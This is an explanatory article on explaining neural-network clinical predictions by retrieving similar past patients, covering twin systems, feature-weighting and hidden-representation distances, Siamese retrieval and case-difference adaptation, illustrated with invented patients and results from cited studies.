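# Explaining a Neural Network's Predictions by Retrieving Similar Past Patients

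## What it means to explain a prediction with past patients

A neural network is a computer model that learns to predict by adjusting a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit known examples. Trained on hospital records, it can estimate a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia or needing intensive care. Even an accurate estimate may give a clinician little to check, because the network computes it through layers of arithmetic whose intermediate results don't correspond to named clinical concepts. One remedy is to accompany the prediction with past patients whom the network treats as similar to the new patient, along with what happened to them.

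The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Medical systems still follow the description in *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994). Its first example is a physician who examines a patient, remembers treating someone with the same important symptoms two weeks earlier, and uses that person's diagnosis and treatment to decide how to diagnose and treat the new patient.

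A *case* is a past patient's recorded findings, stored with the known diagnosis, treatment or outcome. The *case base* is the collection of cases a system retrieves from. For a neural network, it is often the network's training data. The *query patient* is the new patient for whom the system must make or explain a prediction.

### Four steps in a heart clinic

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Feuillâtre, Auffret and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity measures and attribute selection for case-based reasoning*, built a system at Rennes that performs all four. It helps a heart team plan how to replace an aortic valve by catheter instead of surgery. The team must choose a route into the body and a type and size of valve. Each case in the system has three parts: the patient's attributes (age, the diameter of the valve ring, how calcified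 the arteries are), the solution the team chose, and the result, including any complications. The query patient's case has only the attributes filled in.

In the retrieve step, the program computes a distance between the query patient and past cases, then lists as many of the closest cases as the clinician chooses. The distance is a weighted average of the differences in each attribute. The weights come from a decision tree that reproduces how the heart team reasons, so artery diameter, which doctors check early when they choose a route, counts for more than attributes further down the tree. Where an attribute has grades instead of numbers, an expert clinician set the distances by hand, for example 0.15 between no calcification and mild, and 0.90 between none and heavy.

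In the reuse step, each retrieved case votes for its own solution. If k cases are retrieved, each vote has a weight of (k + 1 − rank) ÷ distance, so near cases count for much more than far ones. In an invented example, three cases lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The nearest patient had the valve delivered through the thigh, and the other two through an artery under the collarbone. The thigh route gets 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 votes and the collarbone route gets 2 ÷ 0.2 + 1 ÷ 0.25 = 14, so the screen would show 68 percent for the thigh. Feuillâtre and colleagues present this figure as the level of confidence in the suggestion, but it is a share of votes among a handful of cases and doesn't measure the chance of success.

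In the *revise* step, the clinician evaluates the suggestion, carries out the procedure, and records what the team did and the outcome. Aamodt and Plaza describe this step more broadly, as testing a proposed solution and repairing it if it fails.

In the *retain* step, the finished case becomes part of the case base if the clinician thinks it is informative, making it available for the next query. The clinician can also delete old cases.

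With four cases retrieved, the system suggested the right valve for 90 percent of test patients, compared with 63 percent for a rival distance whose weights an algorithm had learned from data. The 90 percent is probably too high because of how the test cases were made. Feuillâtre and colleagues enlarged a small collection to 138 cases by adding an altered copy of each real one, shifting quantities such as age and weight by up to 10 percent and leaving the solution unchanged. They then tested the system on the copies, and the real cases it could retrieve included each copy's own original. A suggestion counted as right if it matched what the doctors had done, whether or not the patient did well. *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, which describes a physiotherapy system, is stricter, defining the solution as the treatment that led to a successful outcome.

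The Rennes system uses no neural network. It draws its suggestion from past patients, so showing those patients shows where the suggestion came from. *CogCBR*, which screens people's gait for neurodegenerative disease, works the same way, and its developers call such explanations intrinsic, meaning that the retrieved cases are the explanation. When a neural network makes the prediction, retrieved cases no longer automatically explain it. Systems that use cases to explain a separate model generally keep only the retrieve step, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. What a retrieved patient explains then depends on how the system measured similarity.

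### Nearest neighbours and hidden representations

The usual retrieval method is *k-nearest neighbours*, or k-NN. It measures the distance from the query patient to every case and takes the k closest. It can also be used as a predictor, in which case it outputs the majority answer among those k cases, or their average when the outcome is a number such as days in hospital. The standard measure is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each measurement.

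These measurements can also come from inside a neural network. The network passes a patient's findings through a series of layers, and each inner layer computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden representation* of that patient. Training shapes these lists so that the final layer can turn them into a prediction. Two patients with quite different records can have nearly the same list in the last inner layer, and the network will then give them nearly the same output. Running k-NN on these lists finds patients whom the network represents similarly, even if their records differ.

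The patients below and the network that produces their hidden representations are made up. All the small calculations that follow use these patients. Age and respiratory rate are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each hidden representation has only two numbers, though a real one may have hundreds.

| Invented patient | Scaled age, respiratory rate | Hidden representation | Hospital stay | Intensive care |
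|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.2) | unknown | unknown |
| A | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.2) | 6 days | no |
| B | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) | 11 days | yes |
| C | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2) | 8 days | yes |

B is closest to the query patient in age and respiratory rate, at a distance of 0.1, followed by C at 0.2 and A at 0.4. In the hidden representations, A is closest at 0.1, followed by B at 0.3 and C at 0.4. Depending on which distance is used, a clinician who asks for the single most similar patient will see either someone who spent 11 days in hospital and needed intensive care, or someone who went home after 6 days without it. Both answers are correct applications of k-NN. Poché and colleagues note that one can learn something about the data from distances between recorded findings, but little about the inner workings of the model.

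### Three ways to put cases and a network together

In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) define a *twin system* by five features: it combines a neural network with a case-based retriever; the two run as separate modules; both use the same dataset; the retriever's k-NN uses some description of what the network has learned, typically a set of weights on the input features; and the network makes the predictions while the retriever explains them. Switching off the retriever would therefore not change the prediction. The clinician sees the network's output next to a few similar patients and their outcomes.

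This definition leaves out many systems that look like twins. In some, a network extracts features and a k-NN module uses them to make the prediction itself. In others, both modules predict and neither is meant to explain. Keane and Kenny add that a true twin succeeds only if the network is reasonably accurate, the weights reflect what it computes, the neighbours relate to the query in a fairly simple way, and the user knows enough to see how they relate. Physicians are more likely than patients to meet the last condition.

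A second design computes the prediction *from stored cases*. The network turns the query patient into a hidden representation, then takes a vote or a weighted average of the cases near it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that people can inspect, gives the example of a classifier that labels an input by its distances from the training examples in the hidden space. The clinician can see the patients whose outcomes went into the prediction, and removing one of them may change it. However, the step that turns each record into a hidden representation is still as hard to interpret as in any other network.

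*Prototype* networks compare each query patient with a limited set of learned reference points, some of them tied to real training cases, and combine the similarities into a prediction. The clinician sees the prototypes that match most closely. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives two reasons for preferring prototypes to nearest neighbours. Searching a whole training set can be slow, and a patient's nearest neighbours may represent the disease poorly. However, a prototype may not be a real patient.

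Twin systems are the oldest of these attempts to explain a network with cases. Researchers had been combining neural networks and case-based reasoning since 1989, but Keane and Kenny date the first true twins to 1999. That year, a South Korean group used a neural network's feature weights in k-NN, and Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles independently proposed comparing pneumonia patients by their hidden representations. To survey the scattered literature that followed, Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, examined 379 papers more closely and read 90 in full. Only 34 of these described true twin systems, and they covered just 21 distinct systems because groups often published the same one more than once.

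Fewer than five of the papers they examined contained an adequate user test of whether cases made a model easier to interpret. The evidence was little better in the neighbouring field of explaining case-based systems themselves. Gates and Leake's *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* compared sixteen projects. Five had run studies with human subjects, and one of those studies consisted of two experts giving their opinion. For twenty years, then, the claim that past patients make good explanations rested mostly on the observation that doctors themselves reason from past patients.

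### Justification and faithfulness

A past patient shown with a prediction can serve as evidence that the prediction is reasonable, or as evidence of how the network arrived at it. Gates and Leake call the goal of understanding why an answer is good *justification*, and the goal of understanding how the system produced it *transparency*.

For neural networks, the more exact term for the second goal is *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about networks that process language, contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text to accompany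 each decision. The text may read well, but nothing guarantees that it is related to the computation behind the decision. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. A twin system could produce such explanations too, because its explanations also come from a separate component.

Suppose the invented network predicts that the query patient will need intensive care, and the retriever, using age and respiratory rate, returns patient B. B helps justify the prediction because B was the same age, was breathing at almost the same rate, and did need intensive care. A clinician may give that some weight without knowing anything about the network. But B does not explain how the network computed its prediction, because the network's hidden representation places the query patient closer to patient A. Showing A would better reflect the computation, but A was much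 younger and never needed intensive care, so the prediction would look less well supported. A retriever therefore cannot always find one patient who both justifies a prediction and reflects how the network computed it.

Even when similarity is measured inside the network, it doesn't show which features the network relied on. Poché and colleagues observe that if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters while the model relies on the shape. Similarly, patient A's closeness to the query patient shows that the network represents the two in almost the same way at that layer, but not which findings made them similar.

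It is easy to find a past patient who seems to justify a prediction. A retriever that searched only among patients with the predicted outcome would always find one who seemed to confirm it, even when most similar patients had a different outcome. Whether a case is good evidence therefore depends on the patients who were not shown as well as the one who was.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrow two further terms from formal logic to describe how an explanation falls short. *Soundness* is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers all of that system ("the whole truth"). Describing a complicated model by a simpler one reduces soundness. So does presenting a patient as the network's reason when that patient was chosen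 by a distance the network never used. A screen that shows three of the fifty patients averaged in a prediction can be perfectly sound but incomplete, because it leaves out most of what determined the answer.

The two properties also seem to affect users differently. Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people song recommendations from a program that worked partly by finding the 15 listeners most similar to each participant. Different versions of the explanation showed 5, 10 or all 15 of these listeners, and described the rest of the program's reasoning either accurately or in simplified form. Participants who received the fullest and most accurate version had three of the four highest scores for understanding the program, although the researchers had expected the detail to overwhelm them. Completeness appeared to matter more than soundness, but when soundness was very low, people found the explanations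 more demanding and stopped trusting them. With 17 participants spread over four versions, these results are only suggestive, and someone choosing music has more time to read and risks less than a doctor on a ward.

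## Retrieving the patients a trained network treats as similar

A twin system retrieves patients in four steps. Its developers first train the network on past patients, without changing the training to support explanations. They then derive a distance from the trained network, which is a formula that gives a small number for two patients the network treats as similar. When a query patient arrives, the retriever computes the distance from that patient to every case in the case base and ranks the cases from nearest to farthest. Finally, it returns the k nearest cases and those patients' outcomes.

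Ranking patients by distance is routine and fast. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, needed just under two hours on a laptop to prepare 60,000 images for retrieval. Each new query then took up to 30 seconds to prepare and less than 0.05 seconds to match. Deriving the distance is harder, because "treats alike" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and the patients retrieved depend on the definition.

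### One set of weights for every patient

The simplest approach compares patients on their recorded findings but gives more weight to the findings that matter most to the network. For a case x and a query patient q, the distance is

d(x, q) = √ Σ [w_f × (x_f − q_f)]²

where x_f and q_f are the two patients' values for feature f, w_f is the weight of that feature, and the sum runs over all features. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. Weights that stay the same for every query patient are *global* weights.

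Shin, Yun and colleagues (2000) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology worked out how to get such weights from a trained network. In *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning*, they argued that k-NN lacks a way to determine which features matter and that a trained network can provide one.

Their *sensitivity* measure sets one feature to zero in a patient's record, runs the network again and notes how far the output moves. The weight is the average of that change over all n patients in the training data:

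S_f = (1/n) × Σ |P(x) − P(x with feature f set to 0)|

Here P(x) is the network's output for patient x. Suppose that setting respiratory rate to zero changes the invented network's estimated risk of intensive care by 0.30 for patient A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C, an average of 0.45. Setting age to zero changes the estimates by 0.02, 0.07 and 0.06, an average of 0.05. Rescaling these averages to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.9 for respiratory rate and 0.1 for age.

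*A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory-Based Learning to Data Mining*, Phetkaew's set of slides reviewing the Korean paper, gives a version of the formula that divides each change by the original prediction. A fall in risk from 0.02 to 0.01 then counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Zero is also an odd value to choose. On the scaled data it represents the youngest or slowest-breathing patient on record, and no living patient has an unscaled blood sodium level of zero. Kenny and Keane tested an alternative called perturbation, which shifts each feature up and down by 20 percent.

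The Korean group tried three other measures based on the network's internal connections. *Saliency*, for example, multiplies the squared connection weights along each path from a feature to the output, then adds up the results for all paths. *Activity* also takes into account how much each hidden unit's output varies between patients. In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), Keane and Kenny report that sensitivity and activity tended to do best, though the best measure varied with the dataset.

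The group also used the retrieved cases to check the network. In Phetkaew's account, the system gave no answer if the network and the weighted k-NN predicted different classes. For numerical predictions, it gave no answer if the two differed by more than a set amount, and otherwise gave their average. The cases therefore affected the output. In Keane and Kenny's definition, the cases only explain the output, but their survey still counts the group's systems among the first true twins.

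### Weights for one patient

A feature can matter a great deal for some patients and not at all for others. Global weights average over these differences, while *local* weights are specific to the query patient.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, derived local weights for a network that predicted blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex, meal, drinking time and number of drinks. Their program makes many copies of the query, each with one feature altered. It adds a controlled amount of noise to a number, or swaps a category such as "lunch" for another. The network then makes a prediction for every copy, and the program fits a linear model to the results:

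P(x) ≈ b₀ + Σ b_f × x_f, for x close to q

Copies closer to the query count for more in the fit, so the model follows the slope of the network's function at that point. The absolute value of each coefficient, |b_f|, becomes the feature's weight, and k-NN uses these weights to search the real training cases. The altered copies are used only to find the weights, and the user never sees them.

One of their examples shows why this can be worth the extra effort. For a man who had drunk nothing, the number of drinks was the only feature with appreciable weight. As one would expect, his body weight and the length of the evening made no difference, although both affected the prediction for men who had been drinking. A global scheme would still have matched him by body weight.

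The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. But it alters one feature at a time, and some of the altered copies may describe people unlike anyone in the training data. The network's predictions for such people may be a poor guide to its predictions for real patients. Nugent and Cunningham themselves judged the explanations convincing, but they did not test them on users in this paper.

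The Korean group also developed local weights, which are specific to each case. Park, Im and colleagues (2004) trained a network to provide these weights in *MBNR*, and Keane and Kenny report that they did markedly better than global ones. The network produces weights instead of predictions, so the method cannot explain a network that a hospital already has.

### Distance between hidden representations

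Caruana and colleagues (1999) avoided feature weights altogether. Their network predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. To explain a prediction, they proposed running k-NN on the hidden representations of the training patients. If h(x) is the hidden representation of patient x, the distance is

d(x, q) = √ Σ [h_j(x) − h_j(q)]²

with the sum running over the hidden units j. The network has already combined and rescaled the findings by this stage, so the method needs no separate estimate of their importance.

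The paper is often cited as the origin of case-based explanation for networks, but it proposes the method more than it demonstrates it. Keane and Kenny found no detailed results or user trial in it. They suggest that researchers neglected the approach because hidden units seem less transparent than recorded findings.

The invented patients show how much retrieval depends on this choice. The first and last rows of the table repeat the distances from the earlier example, and the middle row adds the weights from the sensitivity calculation.

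| Distance from the query patient | A | B | C | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded findings, unweighted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | B |
| Recorded findings, weighted 0.1 for age and 0.9 for respiratory rate | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | C |
| Hidden representations | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |

Patient C, for instance, has the same respiratory rate as the query patient and differs in age by 0.2, so its weighted distance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Patient B differs only in respiratory rate, by 0.1, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

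Each of the three patients is the most similar under one of the distances, so "most similar patient" has a meaning only for a given distance. The ranking can also depend on where the weight appears in the formula. Phetkaew's slides apply the weight after squaring the difference instead of before. With that formula, C is still the most similar, at 0.063, but B (0.095) is now closer than A (0.126).

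### Weighting by contribution to the prediction

Distances between hidden representations weight every hidden unit equally, though the network's output may depend heavily on some units and hardly at all on others. Kenny and Keane's method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), corrects for this by comparing patients by what each feature contributed to the prediction.

In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is its value times its weight, c_i = x_i × w_i, and the output is the sum of the contributions plus a constant. The same calculation works in the last layer of a network, where a hidden unit's contribution is its activity times the weight of its connection to the predicted class. COLE calculates a list of contributions for each training patient and for the query patient, then runs ordinary k-NN on those lists. The version that uses this element-by-element multiplication,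 or Hadamard product, is called COLE-HP, and the researchers later tested it with people.

Suppose that, in the invented network, the first hidden number had a connection of 1 to the output and the second had one of 0.1. The query patient's hidden representation, (0.6, 0.2), would give contributions of (0.6, 0.02). A's contributions would be (0.5, 0.02) and B's (0.6, 0.05). B would now be nearest to the query patient, at a distance of 0.03 compared with 0.1 for A, because the large difference between B and the query patient is in a number that barely affects the output.

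When several layers lie between the features and the output, a feature has no single weight to multiply by. Kenny and Keane instead estimate each feature's contribution with methods that work backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs layer by layer. One of these methods, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with a reference level and traces how much the difference affected the output.

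Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, write that with this weighting, the nearest neighbours tend to be cases that the network puts in the same class as the query and for which similar features were important. This helps show how the network groups patients, but the neighbours are weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because the search favours patients for whom the network made the same prediction.

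### Learning the distance from examples

A *Siamese network* learns a distance directly. *Applying Class-to-Class Siamese Networks* describes a design in which two identical networks with shared weights each process one input, and a final layer measures the distance between their outputs. Training adjusts these weights until similar cases produce outputs that are close together.

The developer has to say which cases should count as similar. One way is to train on triplets: an anchor case a, a positive case p that should be near it, and a negative case n that should be farther away. The *triplet loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

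L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0)

The loss is zero once the negative case is farther from the anchor than the positive case by at least the margin. With a margin of 1, a positive case at distance 0.4 from the anchor and a negative case at 0.9 give a loss of 0.5, so training widens the gap between the two distances. If the negative case moves out to 1.5, the loss is zero and training makes no further adjustment for this triplet.

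*Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this method to estimate people's ages from 22,578 photographs of faces. A positive case was someone the same age as the anchor, and a negative case was someone at least ten years older or younger. Using the nearest case's age as the estimate gave an average error of 7.5 years, compared with 9.6 years for an unweighted distance on the same image features. A network that predicted age directly had a lower average error of 6.0 years.

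This distance is learned from the true ages, not from the network's predictions. A medical version trained on recorded diagnoses would likewise find patients who are alike in ways related to the diagnosis, but they would not necessarily be the patients that the separate network making the prediction treats as alike. Such a distance therefore suits a system that predicts from cases better than it suits a twin.

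### Which distance matches the network best

Kenny and Keane compared seven ways of weighting features on seven datasets, two of them medical. They measured *agreement*, the share of test cases for which k-NN gave the same answer as the network. The table shows the unweighted distance and four of the seven weightings.

| Distance used by k-NN | Mean agreement, seven datasets | Agreement, breast cancer data |
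|---|---|---|
| Unweighted findings | 0.911 | 0.895 |
| Global weights, sensitivity | 0.944 | 0.877 |
| Global weights, perturbation | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| Local linear model | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.983 |

COLE with DeepLIFT performed best. Local weights were not enough to ensure good results, since the linear model did worse on average than the global methods, although Kenny and Keane used newer software for it rather than Nugent and Cunningham's own program. Poorly chosen weights can also reduce agreement with the network, as sensitivity did on the breast cancer data. On the thyroid data, the unweighted distance agreed with the network on 98.8 percent of cases, and only two of the weightings improved on that.

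For networks that classify images, mean agreement was 0.849 with plain hidden representations, as in Caruana's proposal, and 0.996 with contributions from the same layer. The two methods scored almost the same on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify. The gap was widest on photographs of objects with features from a 572-layer network, where plain representations scored 0.705 and contributions scored 0.984.

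These figures probably overstate slightly how well the weighted methods perform. Kenny and Keane chose datasets on which unweighted k-NN did fairly badly, and they removed the training cases that the network had misclassified. When those cases were left in, agreement was lower, though the methods ranked in much the same order. Removing them would matter more in a hospital, because the similar patient a doctor most needs to see may be one the network misclassified.

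Another reason for caution about COLE's near-perfect scores is that some information about the network's prediction can enter the search. When a network chooses among several classes, COLE computes contributions to the class the network has just predicted. With DeepLIFT, COLE reached an agreement of 1.000 on all three datasets with more than two classes. It averaged 0.983 on the four with only two classes, where the network has a single output and this cannot happen. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a multi-class output layer account for the difference, but their results cannot separate the two explanations.

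Agreement is a limited test because two methods can reach the same answer for different reasons. Separate tests are needed to show whether the neighbours are faithful to the network's computation. Kenny and Keane place their twin systems closer to justification than to transparency.

The choice of method also depends on which version a developer can get. DEEL's *COLE*, the documentation for a software library that implements the method, lists the Hadamard product as the default and cites the original paper as finding it the best. The 2019 comparison ranked DeepLIFT first but did not rank the Hadamard version.

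### A diagnostic network linked to published cases

Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI of clinical decision support systems for differential diagnosis*, built a clinical twin at a clinic in Okayama, Japan. With this system, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms, signs and test results, and a network ranks the possible diseases. The network has 583 inputs and can choose among 1,000 diseases. Its training cases come from textbooks, case reports and other medical literature, so the doctor can look up the source of each one. In one textbook case, a patient has a painful, red and swollen left leg. The diagnosis is cellulitis, and the alternatives include a clot in the calf veins.

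A separate k-NN program supplies the explanation. It finds the cases with the most similar symptoms and combines their diagnoses into a ranking, giving more weight to more similar cases. It does this once for each number of cases from one to ten and keeps the ranking that best matches the network's. The doctor sees the cases used for that ranking, with links to the publications.

Miyachi and colleagues scored the match with normalised discounted cumulative gain, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. Choosing the number of neighbours separately for each patient scored 0.880, while the best fixed number scored 0.843. On the top-ranked disease alone, the scores were 0.865 and 0.704.

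Some improvement was certain, because the best of ten rankings always matches the network at least as well as any one of them. The more interesting result is that the selected rankings were also closer to the correct diagnoses, scoring 0.626 compared with 0.579 for the best fixed number of neighbors. The network itself scored 0.668, so the k-NN ranking most similar to the network's tended to be a better one.

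However, the distance depends only on symptoms, and the network just determines how many of the nearest cases the doctor sees. These cases can be useful evidence for a diagnosis, and the links make that evidence easy to check, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the network treats those patients as similar.

### When the nearest patients mislead

*Missing values* can change which patient is nearest. Suppose the query patient's age is unknown. If a program fills the gap with 0.5, the average age of A, B and C, then C is nearest on the unweighted distance, because C has exactly that age and the same respiratory rate as the query patient. If it fills the gap with zero, A is nearest. If it ignores age, A and C tie at a distance of zero. None of these methods returns B, who was nearest when the age was known.

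Information missing from the records is harder to deal with. If patient A stayed out of intensive care because the family had agreed on comfort care, A's outcome means something quite different from an easy recovery, but no distance measure can account for the agreement unless someone recorded it.

*Uneven density* is a problem because k-NN returns k cases whether or not k good matches exist. A patient with a common illness may have hundreds of close neighbours, while a patient with a rare illness may have little in common with their fifth-nearest case. *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data* (2017), a review of research on predicting from similar patients, describes a study that replaced the fixed number of neighbours with a maximum distance and used every case within it. This method did better than conventional case-based reasoning and several other kinds of model,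 including a neural network.

Retrieved neighbours also need careful interpretation when an outcome is rare. *A case-based reasoning system for neonatal survival and LOS prediction* (2023) uses weighted k-NN without a neural network, and its case base holds 1,346 newborns, of whom 121 died. Five cases drawn from it at random would all be survivors about 62 percent of the time. Five surviving neighbours are therefore only weak reassurance about a sick baby unless the display also shows how common survival is in the whole collection.

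Sometimes the case base contains no patient close to the new one. Ye and colleagues tested this by restricting their case base to people aged 20 to 50 and then predicting the ages of people over 70. The Siamese distance still returned a nearest face every time, and its average error rose to 33.0 years. Large errors were unavoidable, since anyone over 70 is more than 20 years older than everyone in the case base. The network that predicted age directly had the same restricted training and an average error of 32.8 years.

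The network and the retriever may therefore fail together, and a rule that only checks for disagreement between them could miss the failure. The distance to the nearest case is a better warning sign, if the developers have checked which distances are normal for patients the system handles well. The program can then report that it has no comparable patient, which a clinician may find more useful than a bad match.

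Finally, two patients can be close because of *where their data came from*. If one hospital admits sicker patients, a network trained on scans from several hospitals can improve its predictions by learning to recognise that hospital's scanner. Suppose the invented network had a third hidden number, equal to 1 for patients from the query patient's hospital and 0 for all others. If B and C came from that hospital but A did not, A's distance would rise from 0.1 to about 1.0, and B would become the nearest at 0.3.

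In this example the retriever is working correctly, because the network does treat patients from the same hospital as similar. A distance based on recorded findings would hide the problem by returning patients who looked medically alike. Developers can check for it by comparing the share of neighbours from the query patient's hospital with that hospital's share of the case base. A large excess is a good reason to compare patients with the same condition across hospitals before showing any retrieved patients to a doctor. It isn't proof, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients.

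## Adapting a past patient's outcome to the new patient

Even the most similar past patient may differ from the query patient in a way that affects the outcome. Patient A's hidden representation is nearest to the query patient's, but A was much younger, and older patients often take longer to recover. Copying A's outcome gives a prediction of 6 days in hospital, which ignores the age difference.

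A system could instead average several outcomes. The mean stay of A, B and C is 8.3 days. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusual patient, but the result always lies between the shortest and longest stays retrieved. It also does not correct for a difference that all the neighbours share, such as when every retrieved patient is younger than the query patient.

*Adaptation* changes a retrieved outcome to account for particular differences between the past patient and the new one. This requires estimating how much each difference affects the outcome. Experts can write rules for this, but they can rarely anticipate every difference. Partly for this reason, many case-based systems adapt very little or not at all, as Ye (2022) notes in the thesis *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning*.

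### Learning from pairs of past patients

The *case difference heuristic*, which Hanney and Keane introduced in 1996, derives these rules from the case base. A program makes one rule from each pair of stored cases it compares, attributing the difference in their outcomes to the difference in their findings. For a new query, the program retrieves a similar case, works out how the query's findings differ from that case's, and finds the rule based on the most similar difference. It then applies that rule's change in outcome to the retrieved outcome.

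Patients A and C, for example, had the same respiratory rate, but C was older by 0.2 on the scaled measure and stayed 2 days longer. The resulting rule is to add 2 days for an age difference of 0.2. The query patient has the same respiratory rate as C and is older by 0.2, so a program that retrieved C would add 2 days to C's 8-day stay and predict 10 days.

If the program started from A, the age difference would be 0.4, and it could reach the same answer by applying the rule twice. Ye develops a method for building such chains. Each step creates a "ghost case", a patient who never existed. Errors can build up over these steps, so when a ghost case comes close to a stored case, the program can restart from the real one.

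A rule learned from one pair may be wrong about the cause. C needed intensive care and A did not, so C's two extra days may have had nothing to do with age. Combining many pairs evens out chance differences like this, but it doesn't remove a systematic bias. If older patients in the case base often waited for a place in a care home, the days they spent waiting would look like an effect of age.

Someone also has to decide what form the rule takes, such as adding a fixed amount or a percentage. Leake, Ye and Crandall (2021), in *Supporting Case-Based Reasoning with Neural Networks*, give the example of an extra bedroom, which could raise an apartment's price in either way. C's stay was 2 days, or a third, longer than A's. Adding a third to C's 8 days would give 10.7 days, instead of the 10 days from adding 2.

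### A network that predicts the difference

Leake, Ye and Crandall replace the list of rules with a neural network, in a method called *NN-CDH* (neural network based case difference heuristic). They train it on pairs of stored cases. For cases i and j, with findings x and outcomes y, the network receives x_i − x_j and x_j, and learns to predict y_i − y_j. It needs x_j because the same difference may matter more in some patients than in others. For example, ten extra years may lengthen the stay of an 80-year-old much more than that of a 30-year-old.

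For a query patient q and a retrieved patient r, the prediction is

predicted y_q = y_r + g(x_q − x_r, x_r)

where g is the trained adaptation network. Suppose the system retrieves patient A, who stayed 6 days, and the adaptation network predicts a difference of +1.5 days. The answer is then 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 days.

A clinician can check the first number against A's record, which will show whether the stay lasted 6 days, whether anything unusual shortened it, and whether A is a sensible comparison. The clinician can also judge whether an older patient is likely to stay longer, as the plus sign implies. But nothing on the screen shows why the adjustment is 1.5 days instead of 4, which findings produced it, or whether the network trained on any pairs like this one.

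Training on pairs yields many more examples, since 1,000 patients form almost 500,000 pairs, but these still describe only 1,000 people. Leake and colleagues used both pairs of similar cases and pairs chosen at random, so that the network would also learn about large differences. To test the network on unfamiliar queries, they removed each query's closest cases before training.

On a dataset of car prices, with the 100 closest cases removed, copying the nearest remaining case gave an average squared error of 2.04. Rules from single pairs reduced the error only slightly, to 1.97. An ordinary network that predicted the price directly had an error of 0.56, and NN-CDH had an error of 0.26. NN-CDH's advantage was much smaller on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, where the ordinary network did better until 500 cases had been removed. Leake and colleagues suspect that the single-pair rules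 did badly because the program often chose the wrong rule.

Adaptation is more awkward when the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis. Ye extends NN-CDH to this case by having the network predict which category to leave and which to enter. With ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval, this did better than copying the retrieved category on three of five datasets and worse on the other two. Changing the category also makes the explanation harder to present. If the system retrieves patient A, who never needed intensive care, and changes the answer to "yes", the clinician sees a patient whose outcome contradicts the prediction.

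### Testing adaptation on faces

The same approach can work on features from a deep network. In the age-estimation experiment by Ye and colleagues, a network already trained to recognise faces turned each photograph into a list of 2,622 numbers. The adaptation network received the lists for two photographs and learned to predict the age difference between the people in them. A hospital could do the same with hidden representations of scans or records. The experiment was not clinical, but it tested whether adaptation can work on features that have no names.

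The table gives the average error in years for the network that predicts age directly, the Siamese retriever that copies the nearest face's age, and the same retriever with adaptation added.

| Ages in case base | Ages of queries | Direct network | Nearest age, copied | Nearest age, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 5.97 | 7.49 | 7.86 |
| 20 to 50 | Under 20 | 8.95 | 8.62 | 8.09 |
| 20 to 50 | 50 to 70 | 15.51 | 14.85 | 12.02 |
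| 20 to 50 | Over 70 | 32.77 | 33.05 | 28.83 |

Adaptation made the retrieved answer slightly worse on ordinary queries, but it helped every time on people outside the age range of the case base, and there the adapted system also beat the direct network. A clinician would most want help with these people, because no stored patient is a good match for them.

Even with this improvement, the error was still 28.8 years, so a 75-year-old's estimated age would typically be about 46. One likely reason is that the adaptation network trained only on people aged 20 to 50, so it never saw an age difference of more than 30 years. Adaptation can predict outcomes outside the range in the case base, but this result gives little reason to rely on predictions far outside it.

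### Training retrieval and adaptation together

Adaptation made predictions less accurate on ordinary queries because the two networks were trained separately. The Siamese network retrieved people close in age to the query, but the adaptation network was trained on random pairs, most of them much further apart in age, so few of its training examples required small corrections. When Ye and colleagues retrieved faces with a cruder, unweighted distance, the initial predictions were worse, and adaptation reduced the average error from 9.58 to 8.14 years.

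Ye found the same pattern on five other datasets with numerical outcomes. Adaptation reduced the error on all five when ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval selected the case, but increased it on four when a Siamese network did. The worst result was on a dataset about the water resistance of yachts, where the error rose from 2.2 to 7.7 percent. Improving only the retriever can therefore make the whole system less accurate.

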